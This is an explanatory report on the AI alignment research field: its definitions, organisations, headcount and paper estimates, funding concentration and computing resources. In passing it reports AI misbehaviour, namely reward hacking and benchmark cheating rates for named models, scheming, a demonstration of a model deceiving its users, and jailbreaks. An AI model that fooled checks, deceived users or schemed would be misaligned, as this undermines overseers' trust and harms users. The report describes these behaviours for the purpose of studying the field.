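# Who Conducts AI Alignment Research: Concentration of Resources, Outsourcing and New Entrants

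## What is alignment research, and what kinds of organisation do it?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. The problem arises because developers shape a modern AI model's behaviour through training instead of programming it line by line. They train the model on large amounts of text, then adjust it by rewarding some outputs over others, and the model does not always learn the behaviour they wanted. For example, a model rewarded when its code passes an automatic check may learn to fool the check instead of writing code that works, which researchers call reward hacking.

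Alignment researchers work in a handful of large AI companies and in nonprofits, start-ups, universities and government bodies, some of them on temporary placements. They differ a great deal in what they can do. A researcher at the company that built a model may be able to retrain it and examine its internal activity, while a researcher elsewhere may only be able to send it questions.

### Alignment and the wider field of safety

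The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as an AI system's tendency to use its abilities against human intentions, values or norms. Depending on the context, the relevant intentions may be those of the developer, the user, a particular community or society as a whole. The report's glossary describes two ways training can go wrong. In goal misspecification, the developer sets an objective that is a poor stand-in for the real goal, as with the check on the code. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that fits its training data but carries over wrongly to new situations.

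Safety is a broader idea than alignment. The same group defines a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious use or malfunction. A model that gives a user accurate instructions for making a nerve agent has done what the user wanted. Screening its answers, or testing how much it would help an attacker, is therefore safety research but hardly alignment research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) divides safety research into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them once they are running, and preparing society for failures and misuse. Alignment falls mostly within the second and third. The fourth includes work unrelated to a model's goals, such as screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA.

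Researchers define the boundary of alignment research differently. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, list ten alignment failures, including social bias, privacy violations and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, sorted 69,290 conference papers by subject, placing discrimination and loss of privacy under AI ethics, and misalignment and misuse under AI safety. They used a language model to sort the papers and describe the definitions they gave it as their main design decision. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that counts research publications, has a looser test and includes work that bears directly on making AI systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects in the real world. A study of how reliably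 a medical scanner's software handles blurred images could pass that test, but Silva and Oduro would file it under reliability, which they treat as separate from safety.

Most counts of the field measure safety in one of these senses, so they overstate how many people work on alignment, possibly by a lot. The Future of Life Institute (2019), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, reported that only 5 of the 35 papers accepted at a 2019 workshop on safe machine learning dealt with long-term safety or value alignment. One workshop held before chatbots arrived isn't enough to estimate today's ratio, but it illustrates how much a count of safety work can exceed a count of alignment work.

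### Immature methods

Some alignment problems can be measured with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety and security, has a benchmark for reward hacking that puts AI agents in situations where they could cheat and records how often they do. TechRadar reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%. Anyone with an idea for reducing the cheating can test it by measuring a model before and after applying it.

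Chen and colleagues take this kind of measurement further. For each benchmark they work out how much of the possible improvement a new training method achieves:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before the new training and the optimum is 1, so a model that starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.7 has closed half the gap. The researchers then take the geometric mean of the results on three to five benchmarks for the same failure, which is zero if the score on any one of them does not improve. They use several because, when they improved a model against a single benchmark, the gain did not carry over to other tests. Even a fixed score can therefore make a method look better than it is, but it lets researchers discover this.

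Scalable oversight is the problem of overseeing an AI system more capable than its overseers. In one well-known proposal, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. To evaluate this technique, researchers need to know which of the judge's verdicts were right, but the technique is meant for questions where no person can tell. They can test it on easier cases, for instance by giving the judge less information than they have themselves. Success in these tests may not carry over to a system more capable than everyone involved, particularly one that is trying to mislead them. Such a method is immature because it has no agreed test of success and nobody knows whether it works on more capable models.

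Much of alignment research is at this stage. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, wrote in its research agenda that no known technical safeguard is reliable past artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match people across most intellectual work. OpenAI, in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* (2026), wrote that "we do not yet know which approaches will prove most durable", and gave this as one reason for paying outsiders to try other approaches. The UK AISI team plans to sketch safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting, and look for holes in them. It expects to turn many of the holes into well-defined problems that specialists in existing fields can work on. This would test parts of an immature method, though the method as a whole can still fail even when each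 part works.

### From a few nonprofits to a crowded field

For much of the 2010s, only a few small groups worked on alignment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2000, and Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, open from 2005 to 2024, did much of the early work, most of it theoretical. The Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. By then DeepMind and OpenAI were building safety teams, and in 2021 former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Increasingly, only well-funded companies could train the systems most worth studying.

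Other kinds of organisation followed quickly. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers, began in 2021. Britain set up its institute in 2023, the year it hosted an international summit on AI safety. Apollo Research, then a few months old, built a demonstration for the summit in which a language model under pressure deceived its users (Apollo Research, 2024).

Philanthropists, above all Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), funded much of the independent work from early on, and governments and companies later joined them. UK AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) introduced a research fund of over £15 million. The fund has since passed £27 million, and its backers, according to UK AISI, include the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Canadian and Australian government bodies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

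### What each kind of organisation has and lacks

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are the best equipped to do alignment research. Their researchers can use the newest models, the records of how the company trained them, and enough computing power to repeat parts of the training. But these researchers have less freedom, because the company's plans affect which questions get staff and computing time, and the company decides what its employees may publish.

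Independent nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR choose their own research questions and can change them. However, they do not train frontier models, so they need a developer's permission for any access to those models beyond what is publicly available, and the developer sets conditions on that access.

Apollo Research, which is independent but also offers a monitoring product, has both set its own research priorities and agreed terms for working inside a developer. Its early work was mostly testing current models for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced that its first priority was now to find out whether and how scheming will arise in future models. In November OpenAI agreed to let six of Apollo's staff work inside the company for four months. Under the terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat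 Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo will publish its reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. By early December the two were arguing in public. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI was not giving the access it had promised, and OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the offer.

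Commercial safety firms, such as Gray Swan and Goodfire, sell tools and tests. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Sales can free a firm from seeking grants, but they tie its research to what customers will buy. Those customers can include the developers whose models the firm assesses.

University groups have perhaps the widest freedom to choose questions and publish answers, and they can easily consult colleagues in economics, cognitive science or mathematics. Few can pay for as much computing as developers use, and many work on open-weight models, which anyone can download, retrain and inspect. Casper, Mindermann and colleagues estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability, so university groups can examine models thoroughly, but usually not the latest ones.

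Government institutes test models, do their own research and give grants. UK AISI's *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) lists ten papers that its staff presented at that year's NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, on subjects from misuse safeguards to loss of control. An institute can bring rival companies together more easily than a nonprofit can, but it depends on developers for access to their unreleased models, and its remit can change with the government's priorities. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, ministers also shifted its focus towards crime and national security.

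Fellowship programmes are funded placements, lasting several months, in which a newcomer does research under a mentor. They attract many applicants but usually rely on other organisations for mentors, and often for models and computing power. Some programmes belong to a larger organisation. Apart Research, a nonprofit, runs fellowships and weekend research contests alongside its own studies of manipulation by AI. Developers also run fellowships. Chen and colleagues' study of ten alignment failures came out of Anthropic's, and OpenAI (2026) announced one for external researchers that runs from September 2026 to February 2027.

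Most funders do no research themselves, but they decide which applicants can do it. Projects funded by the Alignment Project typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and some also receive computing power. When OpenAI gave the fund $7.5 million, it said the money would not influence how the fund selects projects.

### How the kinds mix

Few of these organisations work alone. *What holds AI safety together?*, by a group of social science PhD students, maps co-authorship across 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. Fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation, but the share was over 60% among the quarter with the highest betweenness centrality, a measure of how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others in the network. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were the three institutions with the most papers, but they ranked well below the elite universities for how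 well connected they were. The students compare the field to a trading zone, where institutions exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while staying independent.

The students picked the 200 papers by hand, starting from landmark papers and reading lists, and a different selection could change the results. One reader objected that the selection might leave out many papers from fellowship programmes. The students accepted that fellows may give their university as their affiliation, which would make universities look more central than they are.

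*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, December 2026) has authors from most of these kinds of organisation. It sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common in a model during reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training. Four of the seven authors work at Apollo Research, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research employ one each. A note under their names attributes the research agenda and the broader judgments to the Apollo authors, whose views the others and their institutions may not share. One of the Apollo authors is Meinke, whose argument with OpenAI over access became public in the same week. Counting by the authors' employers would credit the paper to two frontier developers and two independent organisations, while counting by lead organisation would credit it to Apollo alone.

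## How many people and papers are there, and where do they sit?

No official body counts the people who work on alignment. The available figures come mostly from volunteers, who either list organisations and guess how many people work at each, or collect papers and sort them by subject. Nearly all of these figures cover AI safety research, a wider category than alignment. They show the field growing quickly, but differ on its size and on how much of the work the frontier developers do.

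### People

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) estimated that the field had about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical work, meaning research on AI systems themselves, and 100 in non-technical work such as policy research and advocacy. One FTE equals one person working full time. In September 2025, the same author estimated about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs.

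The method was simple. The author looked for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, checked each one's team page, LinkedIn presence and publications, and made an intuitive guess at how many of its people worked on safety. The technical list has about 70 entries. Grouped by kind of organisation, and without the closed groups and one duplicate, it comes out roughly like this:

| Kind of organisation | Technical FTEs, 2025 | Largest entries |
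|---|---|---|
| Independent organisations, including start-ups and training programmes | 340 | Apart Research (40), METR (31), Goodfire (29) |
| University groups | 130 | Stanford Center for AI Safety (20) |
| Frontier developers | 90 | Anthropic (40), Google DeepMind (30), OpenAI (15) |
| Government bodies | 50 | UK AISI (50) |

On these figures, developers employ only about one in seven technical safety researchers, and more than half work in independent organisations. Many of those organisations are tiny. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field built from 323 dated events, records 24 new organisations in 2024, more than in any other year. It describes many of them as specialist groups of one to five people. The history covers recent years more thoroughly than early ones, so some of the apparent growth may come from better records.

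Readers of the headcount reported errors in both directions. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which has 10 people on the list, thought the real number was about 18. Another reader believed Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. On the non-technical side, someone at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on questions relevant to advanced AI.

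A more basic objection was that the list counts only people who work at organisations known for AI safety. It would probably miss a professor whose students study why language models give false answers but who has never called the group a safety group. The list also leaves out many Chinese institutes, including some that do use the safety label. The author accepted that the number is a proxy. Researchers outside the recognised organisations write most of the conference papers on safety, so leaving them out probably matters more than any wrong guess about a single team.

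The growth rate is less certain than the total. An increase from 300 to 600 in three years is 26% a year, but part of it comes from organisations that already existed in 2022 and that the author had missed. The author also fitted a curve to the whole period since 2010, which gave 21% a year, but counted each organisation at its 2025 size in every year since its founding. This puts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, when the company had barely started. Counting this way inflates the early years and makes growth look slower than it was. It gives about 50 people for 2015, while a reader who was around at the time remembered 30 at most.

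Another reader noticed that each new version of the estimate raised the figures for past years. The estimate of technical researchers in 2016 went from under 50 in the first version to over 100 in the second. The reader suggested that if the 2025 figure is too low by as much as the earlier ones were, the true number is 50% to 100% higher, or between 900 and 1,200 technical FTEs. Part of the revision came from a change in how the author modelled growth, so this range is a rough upper estimate.

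By spring 2026 nobody had published a comparable update for the whole field, but a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), gave a new figure for the developers. Olson asked the companies how many people they had working on safety, and when they declined to say, turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. According to Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of the 373.

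That is three times the 40 people counted at Anthropic in the 2025 headcount. Hiring in the six months between the two counts may explain some of the difference, but the definitions explain more. The headcount's author looked for teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability. Glass.ai also included security staff, people trying to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all said that the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic said that all its key teams do safety work. The developers probably employ several hundred people on safety broadly defined, and a smaller, unknown number on alignment.

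### Papers

Papers are easier to count than people, because conferences publish lists of what they accept. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) covers the 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences. It used a language model to classify each paper from its title and abstract, keeping safety separate from fairness, truthfulness and the reliability of ordinary systems, and found 2,328 safety papers, 4.2% of the total.

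Silva and Oduro's study of ten conferences, which includes those three, makes it possible to check the trend:

| Year | Safety papers at the three conferences | Share of acceptances | Share at Silva and Oduro's ten conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | not covered |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | not covered |

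The two series match closely, and both rise most sharply between 2023 and 2024, the first full year after chatbots became popular. However, both groups used models from the same developer, DeepSeek, which may make the same mistakes, so the match is slightly weaker evidence than it looks. Silva and Oduro therefore repeated part of their work with a model from Google. The two models agreed on whether to count a paper as safety or ethics research 98% of the time. They agreed on whether safety or ethics was a main concern of the paper or a side note 85% of the time. Corrected for chance, that second figure is 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One author reviewed 34 of these disagreements and sided with the original model in 29.

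That second judgment cut Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182, so nearly a third of the papers that initially looked like safety research mentioned safety only in passing.

The subjects of the 2,328 papers at the three conferences show how much of this is alignment research:

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Alignment training | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause errors) | 298 |
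| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 |
| Safeguards | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 |
| Monitoring | 53 |
| Safety of several AI systems interacting | 45 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of how idealised agents behave) | 27 |
| Policy and governance | 26 |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 9 |
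| All others | 18 |

Alignment training, scalable oversight, scheming, agent foundations and control make up 691 papers, or 30%. Adding all of interpretability brings the share to 58%, but this overcounts alignment work, since many interpretability papers study how a model works without any link to its goals. On this evidence, between a third and a half of conference safety papers are about alignment, far more than the 5 in 35 at the 2019 workshop.

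The counts for small categories are less reliable. Silva and Oduro found 28 papers on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk combined, while the three-conference count found 101, despite covering fewer conferences. Some of the difference is because the three-conference count also includes 2026. The rest probably comes from how each group told its model to classify papers that fit two subjects, such as a red-teaming study that tests for a dangerous ability.

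These small numbers reflect where safety researchers publish. Much of their work on control and scheming appears as preprints, company reports and blog posts, some of which they never submit to a conference. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes an attempt to find more safety papers by following citations. Its author started with about 350 known safety papers, collected the roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's model Claude read the ones it was confident were about safety. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers, but it has few blog posts and leans towards the topics of the first 350 papers.

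The total is much larger under a broad definition. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, uses one and reports that researchers released about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023. The three-conference count has 215 for 2019 to 2023. The observatory also searched a much larger body of literature, so the definition explains only part of the gap. The biggest producers in its count were Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, which are among the biggest producers of AI research of any kind. Organisations founded to work on alignment would be unlikely to stand out in a collection of that size.

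### Who gets the credit

Most of the papers have authors from more than one place, so each organisation's count depends on how papers are credited. For the three-conference count, the researchers searched the full text of the safety papers for the names of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked each match and picked the organisation that had led the work. By this measure, MATS led the most papers, with 48, followed by Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal with close ties to universities, with 46, and Google DeepMind with 42. When ranked by the number of papers with at least one author from the organisation, the developers come first, with 107 papers for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic.

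Both rankings can be right. For example, a doctoral student at the University of Toronto might spend a few months as a MATS fellow and write a paper under a mentor from Google DeepMind. The student would be first author and list Toronto as an affiliation, the mentor would be last author and list Google DeepMind, and they would thank MATS at the end of the paper.

- By lead organisation, the paper belongs to MATS. The researchers credit a fellowship programme with hosting the work even if its name appears only in the acknowledgements, and they credit a company only if its own authors led the paper.
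- By any affiliation, Google DeepMind gains a paper, because one of its employees is an author.
- In a co-authorship network based on affiliations, the paper creates a link between Toronto and Google DeepMind, and MATS does not appear at all.

A few hundred papers of this sort are enough to change whether the field appears to be led by training programmes and universities or dominated by developers. Google DeepMind led 42 of its 107 papers, and its staff helped with the other 65, which somebody else led. This suggests that the company contributes heavily to outside research through mentoring and co-authorship. But a list of authors can't show whether the mentor in the example suggested the question or only commented on drafts, so neither ranking measures who decides what the field studies.

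The order of the top three depends partly on a counting rule that favours Mila. The researchers were deliberately lenient when assigning papers to organisations other than companies, so Mila's total includes some papers that its members only co-authored or mentored. They did not do this for Google DeepMind or Anthropic, whose totals would otherwise have been considerably higher.

### Growth from outside the dedicated community

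The search for organisations linked 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 to a known safety organisation or funder. For 2026, it linked 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the researchers could retrieve. The dedicated community therefore published 30 times as many papers, while its share fell from 56% to 16%. People with no visible link to it produced 800 of the 945 additional papers.

The starting share is unreliable because it is based on only nine papers, so a single paper moves it by 11 percentage points. Missing affiliations are a smaller problem, since the researchers estimate that they overlooked about 10% of affiliations, and correcting for this would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%. They also worked from a list of organisations they already knew, so a new group missing from the list would count as outside the community.

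Defining safety is the harder problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model by having people compare its answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. Alignment researchers helped develop it, and companies then adopted it as a standard step in making chatbots useful. *A genealogy of AI safety* searches for preprints using terms related to RLHF and finds 25 from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. An engineer who makes RLHF cheaper may care only about building a better product, but the paper's abstract will still describe making a model follow human preferences, and a classifier could reasonably label the paper as alignment training.

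Some of the growth from outside may therefore be ordinary machine learning that has come to resemble safety research. As a rough test, suppose a stricter reader accepted all 150 papers linked to the dedicated community as safety research, but only a quarter of the other 804. The community's share would then be 43%. To bring it back to the 56% of 2019, the reader would have to reject about 85% of the outside papers. That is possible but would be severe, because those papers already passed a screen designed to exclude fairness, general reliability and other neighbouring subjects. The fall in the community's share is probably real, though smaller than the raw figures suggest.

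People disagree about the value of the outsiders' papers. The former financial trader who compiled the citation database, then new to the field, thought that most of its papers lacked substance and that academics wrote them mainly to build a reputation. The researchers who did the three-conference count considered scoring each paper's relevance to catastrophic risk, but found that language models did this poorly and that people contradicted one another. They saw the growth as a reason to try to improve the work of researchers already interested in safety rather than focus on recruiting more.

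The 2025 estimate of 600 technical FTEs therefore leaves out the larger group of people who now write safety papers. Few of them work on safety full time. A professor with one safety paper among ten might add a tenth of an FTE, so the true number of FTEs could be much closer to 600 than the number of authors suggests.

### Who works with whom

The co-authorship study *What holds AI safety together?* covers 200 papers by 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. The way the students built the network partly explains why the three developers ranked below the elite universities despite publishing the most.

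In the network of individuals, every pair of authors on a paper gets a link, and the strength of the link depends on the number of authors, n:

link strength = 1 / √(n − 1)

The link between two coauthors has a strength of 1 if they wrote the paper alone and one third if the paper has ten authors. This reduces the influence of papers with long author lists, but large teams still count for more than small ones. Each person on the ten-author paper has nine links, which add up to 3, compared with 1 for each person on the two-author paper.

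For institutions, the students multiplied the number of authors from one by the number from the other and took a logarithm:

link strength = ln(1 + authors from A × authors from B)

A paper with five authors from each of two institutions creates a link between them with a strength of 3.3, and one with nine authors from the first and one from the second creates a link of 2.3. If all ten authors come from the same company, the paper makes the company's circle on the map larger but adds no link. The students then ranked institutions by eigenvector centrality, which is high for those with strong links to others that are themselves well connected. A developer that does much of its research in-house can therefore publish more than any university and still rank low.

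Researchers with more than one affiliation create many of the links between institutions. Most of them moved between sectors in mid-career, rather than publishing at a university as graduate students and then taking a job in industry. Over 95% of institutions belong to a single connected network. The study also measured whether institutions tend to work with others of their own type, on a scale where 1 means they always do and 0 means type makes no difference. The result was 0.09, so companies, universities and nonprofits mix quite freely.

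Google DeepMind staff worked on 65 conference papers that others led, which conflicts with the picture of developers as insular. Much of the conflict probably comes from the choice of papers. The students wanted the works that practitioners regard as the canon, which would include the large in-house reports that developers publish themselves. A conference sample misses most of those reports and includes many papers that students wrote with a company mentor. The reader who objected to the missing fellowship papers estimated that the programmes' websites list 400 to 500. Adding the missing ones would probably show more links between developers and outsiders.

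Safety researchers seem to work with AI ethics researchers much less often than with safety researchers in other kinds of organisation. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped co-authorship across both fields and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field.

### How much of the developers' research is safety?

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke tried to estimate the share of three developers' research that goes to safety. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications page, then used a Google model to classify each title as safety, capabilities or something else. A curve fitted to the results showed the safety share rising at OpenAI, rising slightly from a lower level at Google DeepMind, and falling steadily at Anthropic. Based on the companies' reputations, he had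 expected the opposite.

A reader soon pointed out that Finke's program had not searched Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company puts many of its safety posts. Finke also acknowledged that a post on a company's front page differs from an entry in a list of papers, and that companies have different standards for what deserves a post. Better data collection could fix some of these problems.

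Unpublished work is a more serious obstacle. Companies don't publish most of the research that makes their best models more capable, since competitors could use it, but they have less reason to hide safety research and may gain goodwill from publishing it. Suppose a company carries out 100 safety projects and 900 capability projects in a year, so safety is 10% of its research. If it publishes 80 of the safety projects and 20 of the capability projects, safety makes up 80% of what outsiders can see. If it does the same research the next year but publishes 80 projects of each kind, perhaps because it has more products to promote, that share drops to 50%.

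This could explain Anthropic's apparent decline, as Finke himself suggested. Similarly, safety makes up a low share of Google DeepMind's visible output because the company publishes a great deal of scientific work unrelated to language models. Finke hoped that successful capability research would at least become public after about six months, but a reader replied that frontier developers rarely share it at all. Outsiders can't work out the real share of safety research by sorting published titles more carefully, because they would need the companies' internal records of staff time and computing use.

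## How concentrated are money, computing power and model access?

Developers keep those internal records private, but grant databases, Anthropic's securities filing and a few outside investigations show a lot about who holds the field's resources. One philanthropic funder supplies more than half of the known donations for work outside the companies. Computing power and model access are harder to measure and probably more concentrated, because a handful of developers own the most capable models and decide who else can study them.

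### Money

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety*. In 2025, Coefficient Giving alone gave about 45 times as much. Manifund, a website where donors choose among publicly posted projects, lists 13 funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), including Coefficient and itself. It uses the figures that funders publish on their own pages and estimates the rest.

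| Funder | Where the money comes from | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected for 2026 ($ million) | Staff (FTE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | 409 | 1,000 | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors it advises | 60 | 200 | 18 |
| Macroscopic | Not stated | 30 | 100 | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | Not stated | 100 | 12 |
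| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | 35 | 64 | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 45 | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | 15 | 40 | 1 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient and others | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers, a German technology investor | Not stated | 10 | 2 |
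| Manifund | Users of its website | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Public donations | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | | 566 | 1,852 | 140 |

Coefficient's share of the total falls from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026. Its own giving more than doubles, but the other funders' combined giving grows more than fivefold. To take account of every funder's share, economists often calculate an effective number:

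effective number of funders = 1 / (sum of the squares of each funder's share)

On this measure, ten funders of equal size would score 10. The 13 funders on this list score 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026, so the money is about as concentrated as if two equal funders supplied all of it for 2025 and three for 2026.

These figures are rough. The 2025 total omits whatever Astralis and GTR gave that year, which slightly overstates Coefficient's share. Some money is counted twice because Coefficient funds part of what BlueDot gives away. However, Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and offered about $5 million for Lightcone Commons' first round. He and Tuna supply about 56% of the 2026 total when it is counted by donor instead of by organisation.

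The $1 billion is the least certain number in the table, since Coefficient has set it aside for catastrophic risks of every kind, including pandemics. If a quarter of it went to risks other than AI, Coefficient's share would be 47%. The figure is also hard to reconcile with an interview described in TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, in which Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said he expected it to give about $2 billion to all causes in 2026, roughly half of it to global health charities. With another $1 billion going to catastrophic risks, almost nothing would be left for anything else, unless one of the figures covers more than a year. By mid-October, Coefficient's public databases listed $287 million in relevant grants for 2026, and Manifund found about $240 million more missing from them.

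Two other forecasts have little evidence behind them. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is an extrapolation from $130 million in grants that the foundation said in June it was finalising. By November it had not published a list of those grants. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that it has since taken down.

The table covers philanthropy, so it leaves out most of the money from governments and companies, such as the UK-led Alignment Project and the developers' spending on their own staff. It also leaves out a pledge by the chip maker NVIDIA to give British researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years, for work on the safety and security of AI agents. Including these would reduce Coefficient's share of the field's total resources, but few nonprofits could replace a Coefficient grant with money from these sources. Coefficient finds most of its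 grants through its own research, though it runs some open calls. The next four funders in the table had no open call for proposals in November 2026.

Coefficient's funding can quickly build up a group outside the frontier developers. In July 2026, Coefficient announced its largest grant, $160 million for one such group, Resolution. That is slightly more than the other listed funders gave in total in 2025. Redwood Research received more than $70 million over two years, and Coefficient wants to fund more organisations at this scale. Project Tailwind, its call for people to start new AI safety organisations, offers $200,000 to $2 million initially, and $20 million to more than $200 million for groups ready to expand.

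A grant of this size lets a group hire staff and plan several years ahead, but it also makes changing funders hard. Of the other funders on the list, only the OpenAI Foundation and Longview expect to give at least $160 million across all their grantees in 2026. If Coefficient did not renew a grant like Resolution's, probably no single funder would replace it.

### Wealth from AI companies

Coefficient's money comes overwhelmingly from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune. When it invests in AI companies, by default it donates the shares to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial interest in businesses its policy grants might affect. Other funders depend more directly on AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021 (Financial Express, *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*, 2026).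 Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, so even a small remaining stake would be worth a great deal.

The OpenAI Foundation and Tallinn account for about $294 million of the 2026 total, or 16%. The share that comes from AI wealth may be higher, since Longview's donors are mostly unnamed and Macroscopic invests for profit in the areas it funds. It may be lower, since Tallinn was rich before Anthropic existed. Either way, most donations in 2026 do not come directly from holdings in the frontier developers.

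This could change quickly. Nan Ransohoff of Stripe, a payments company, estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion between them for philanthropy. If they gave away 10% of that in a year, they would give $37 billion. Nobody knows how much would go to AI safety, but 1% of the $37 billion would be $370 million, nearly as much as Coefficient gave in 2025.

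Much of this wealth is in shares that are hard to sell until the companies list on a stock exchange. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its application to list. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), 5% of the company's shares will go to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. That would be worth about $48 billion at the May valuation, but the fund's spending priorities may have little to do with alignment. The filing also creates special votes for employees. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that these votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares employees have pledged to charity.

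If the value of these companies halved, so would Ransohoff's $37 billion a year. Grants already paid would be safe, and funders with cash in reserve could keep giving for a while. Organisations that had hired people in expectation of the next grant would be most at risk. Something similar happened in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund, financed by the founders of a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed along with the exchange. The fund had opened only nine months earlier, and some grantees never received money they had planned on.

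TNW argues that a fall in valuations would shrink the budget for auditing AI just as audits became more necessary. That would be true if a serious accident caused the fall, since the field would need more investigators and have less money to pay them. But if valuations fell because models had stopped improving, overseeing future models would be less urgent. Coefficient would offer only partial protection in either case, because Meta, Facebook's parent company, is also spending heavily on AI, so any Meta shares Coefficient's donors still hold would probably lose value too.

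### How developers divide their computing power

Resolution's $160 million grant is small compared with what AI developers spend on computing. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses Anthropic's filing to show that the company's quarterly spending on computing and infrastructure quadrupled in a year, reaching $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic spends as much as the grant in under three days. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to the research institute Epoch AI. If the 13 funders' grantees spent every dollar they received in 2026 on computing, the total would be less than 4% of that amount.

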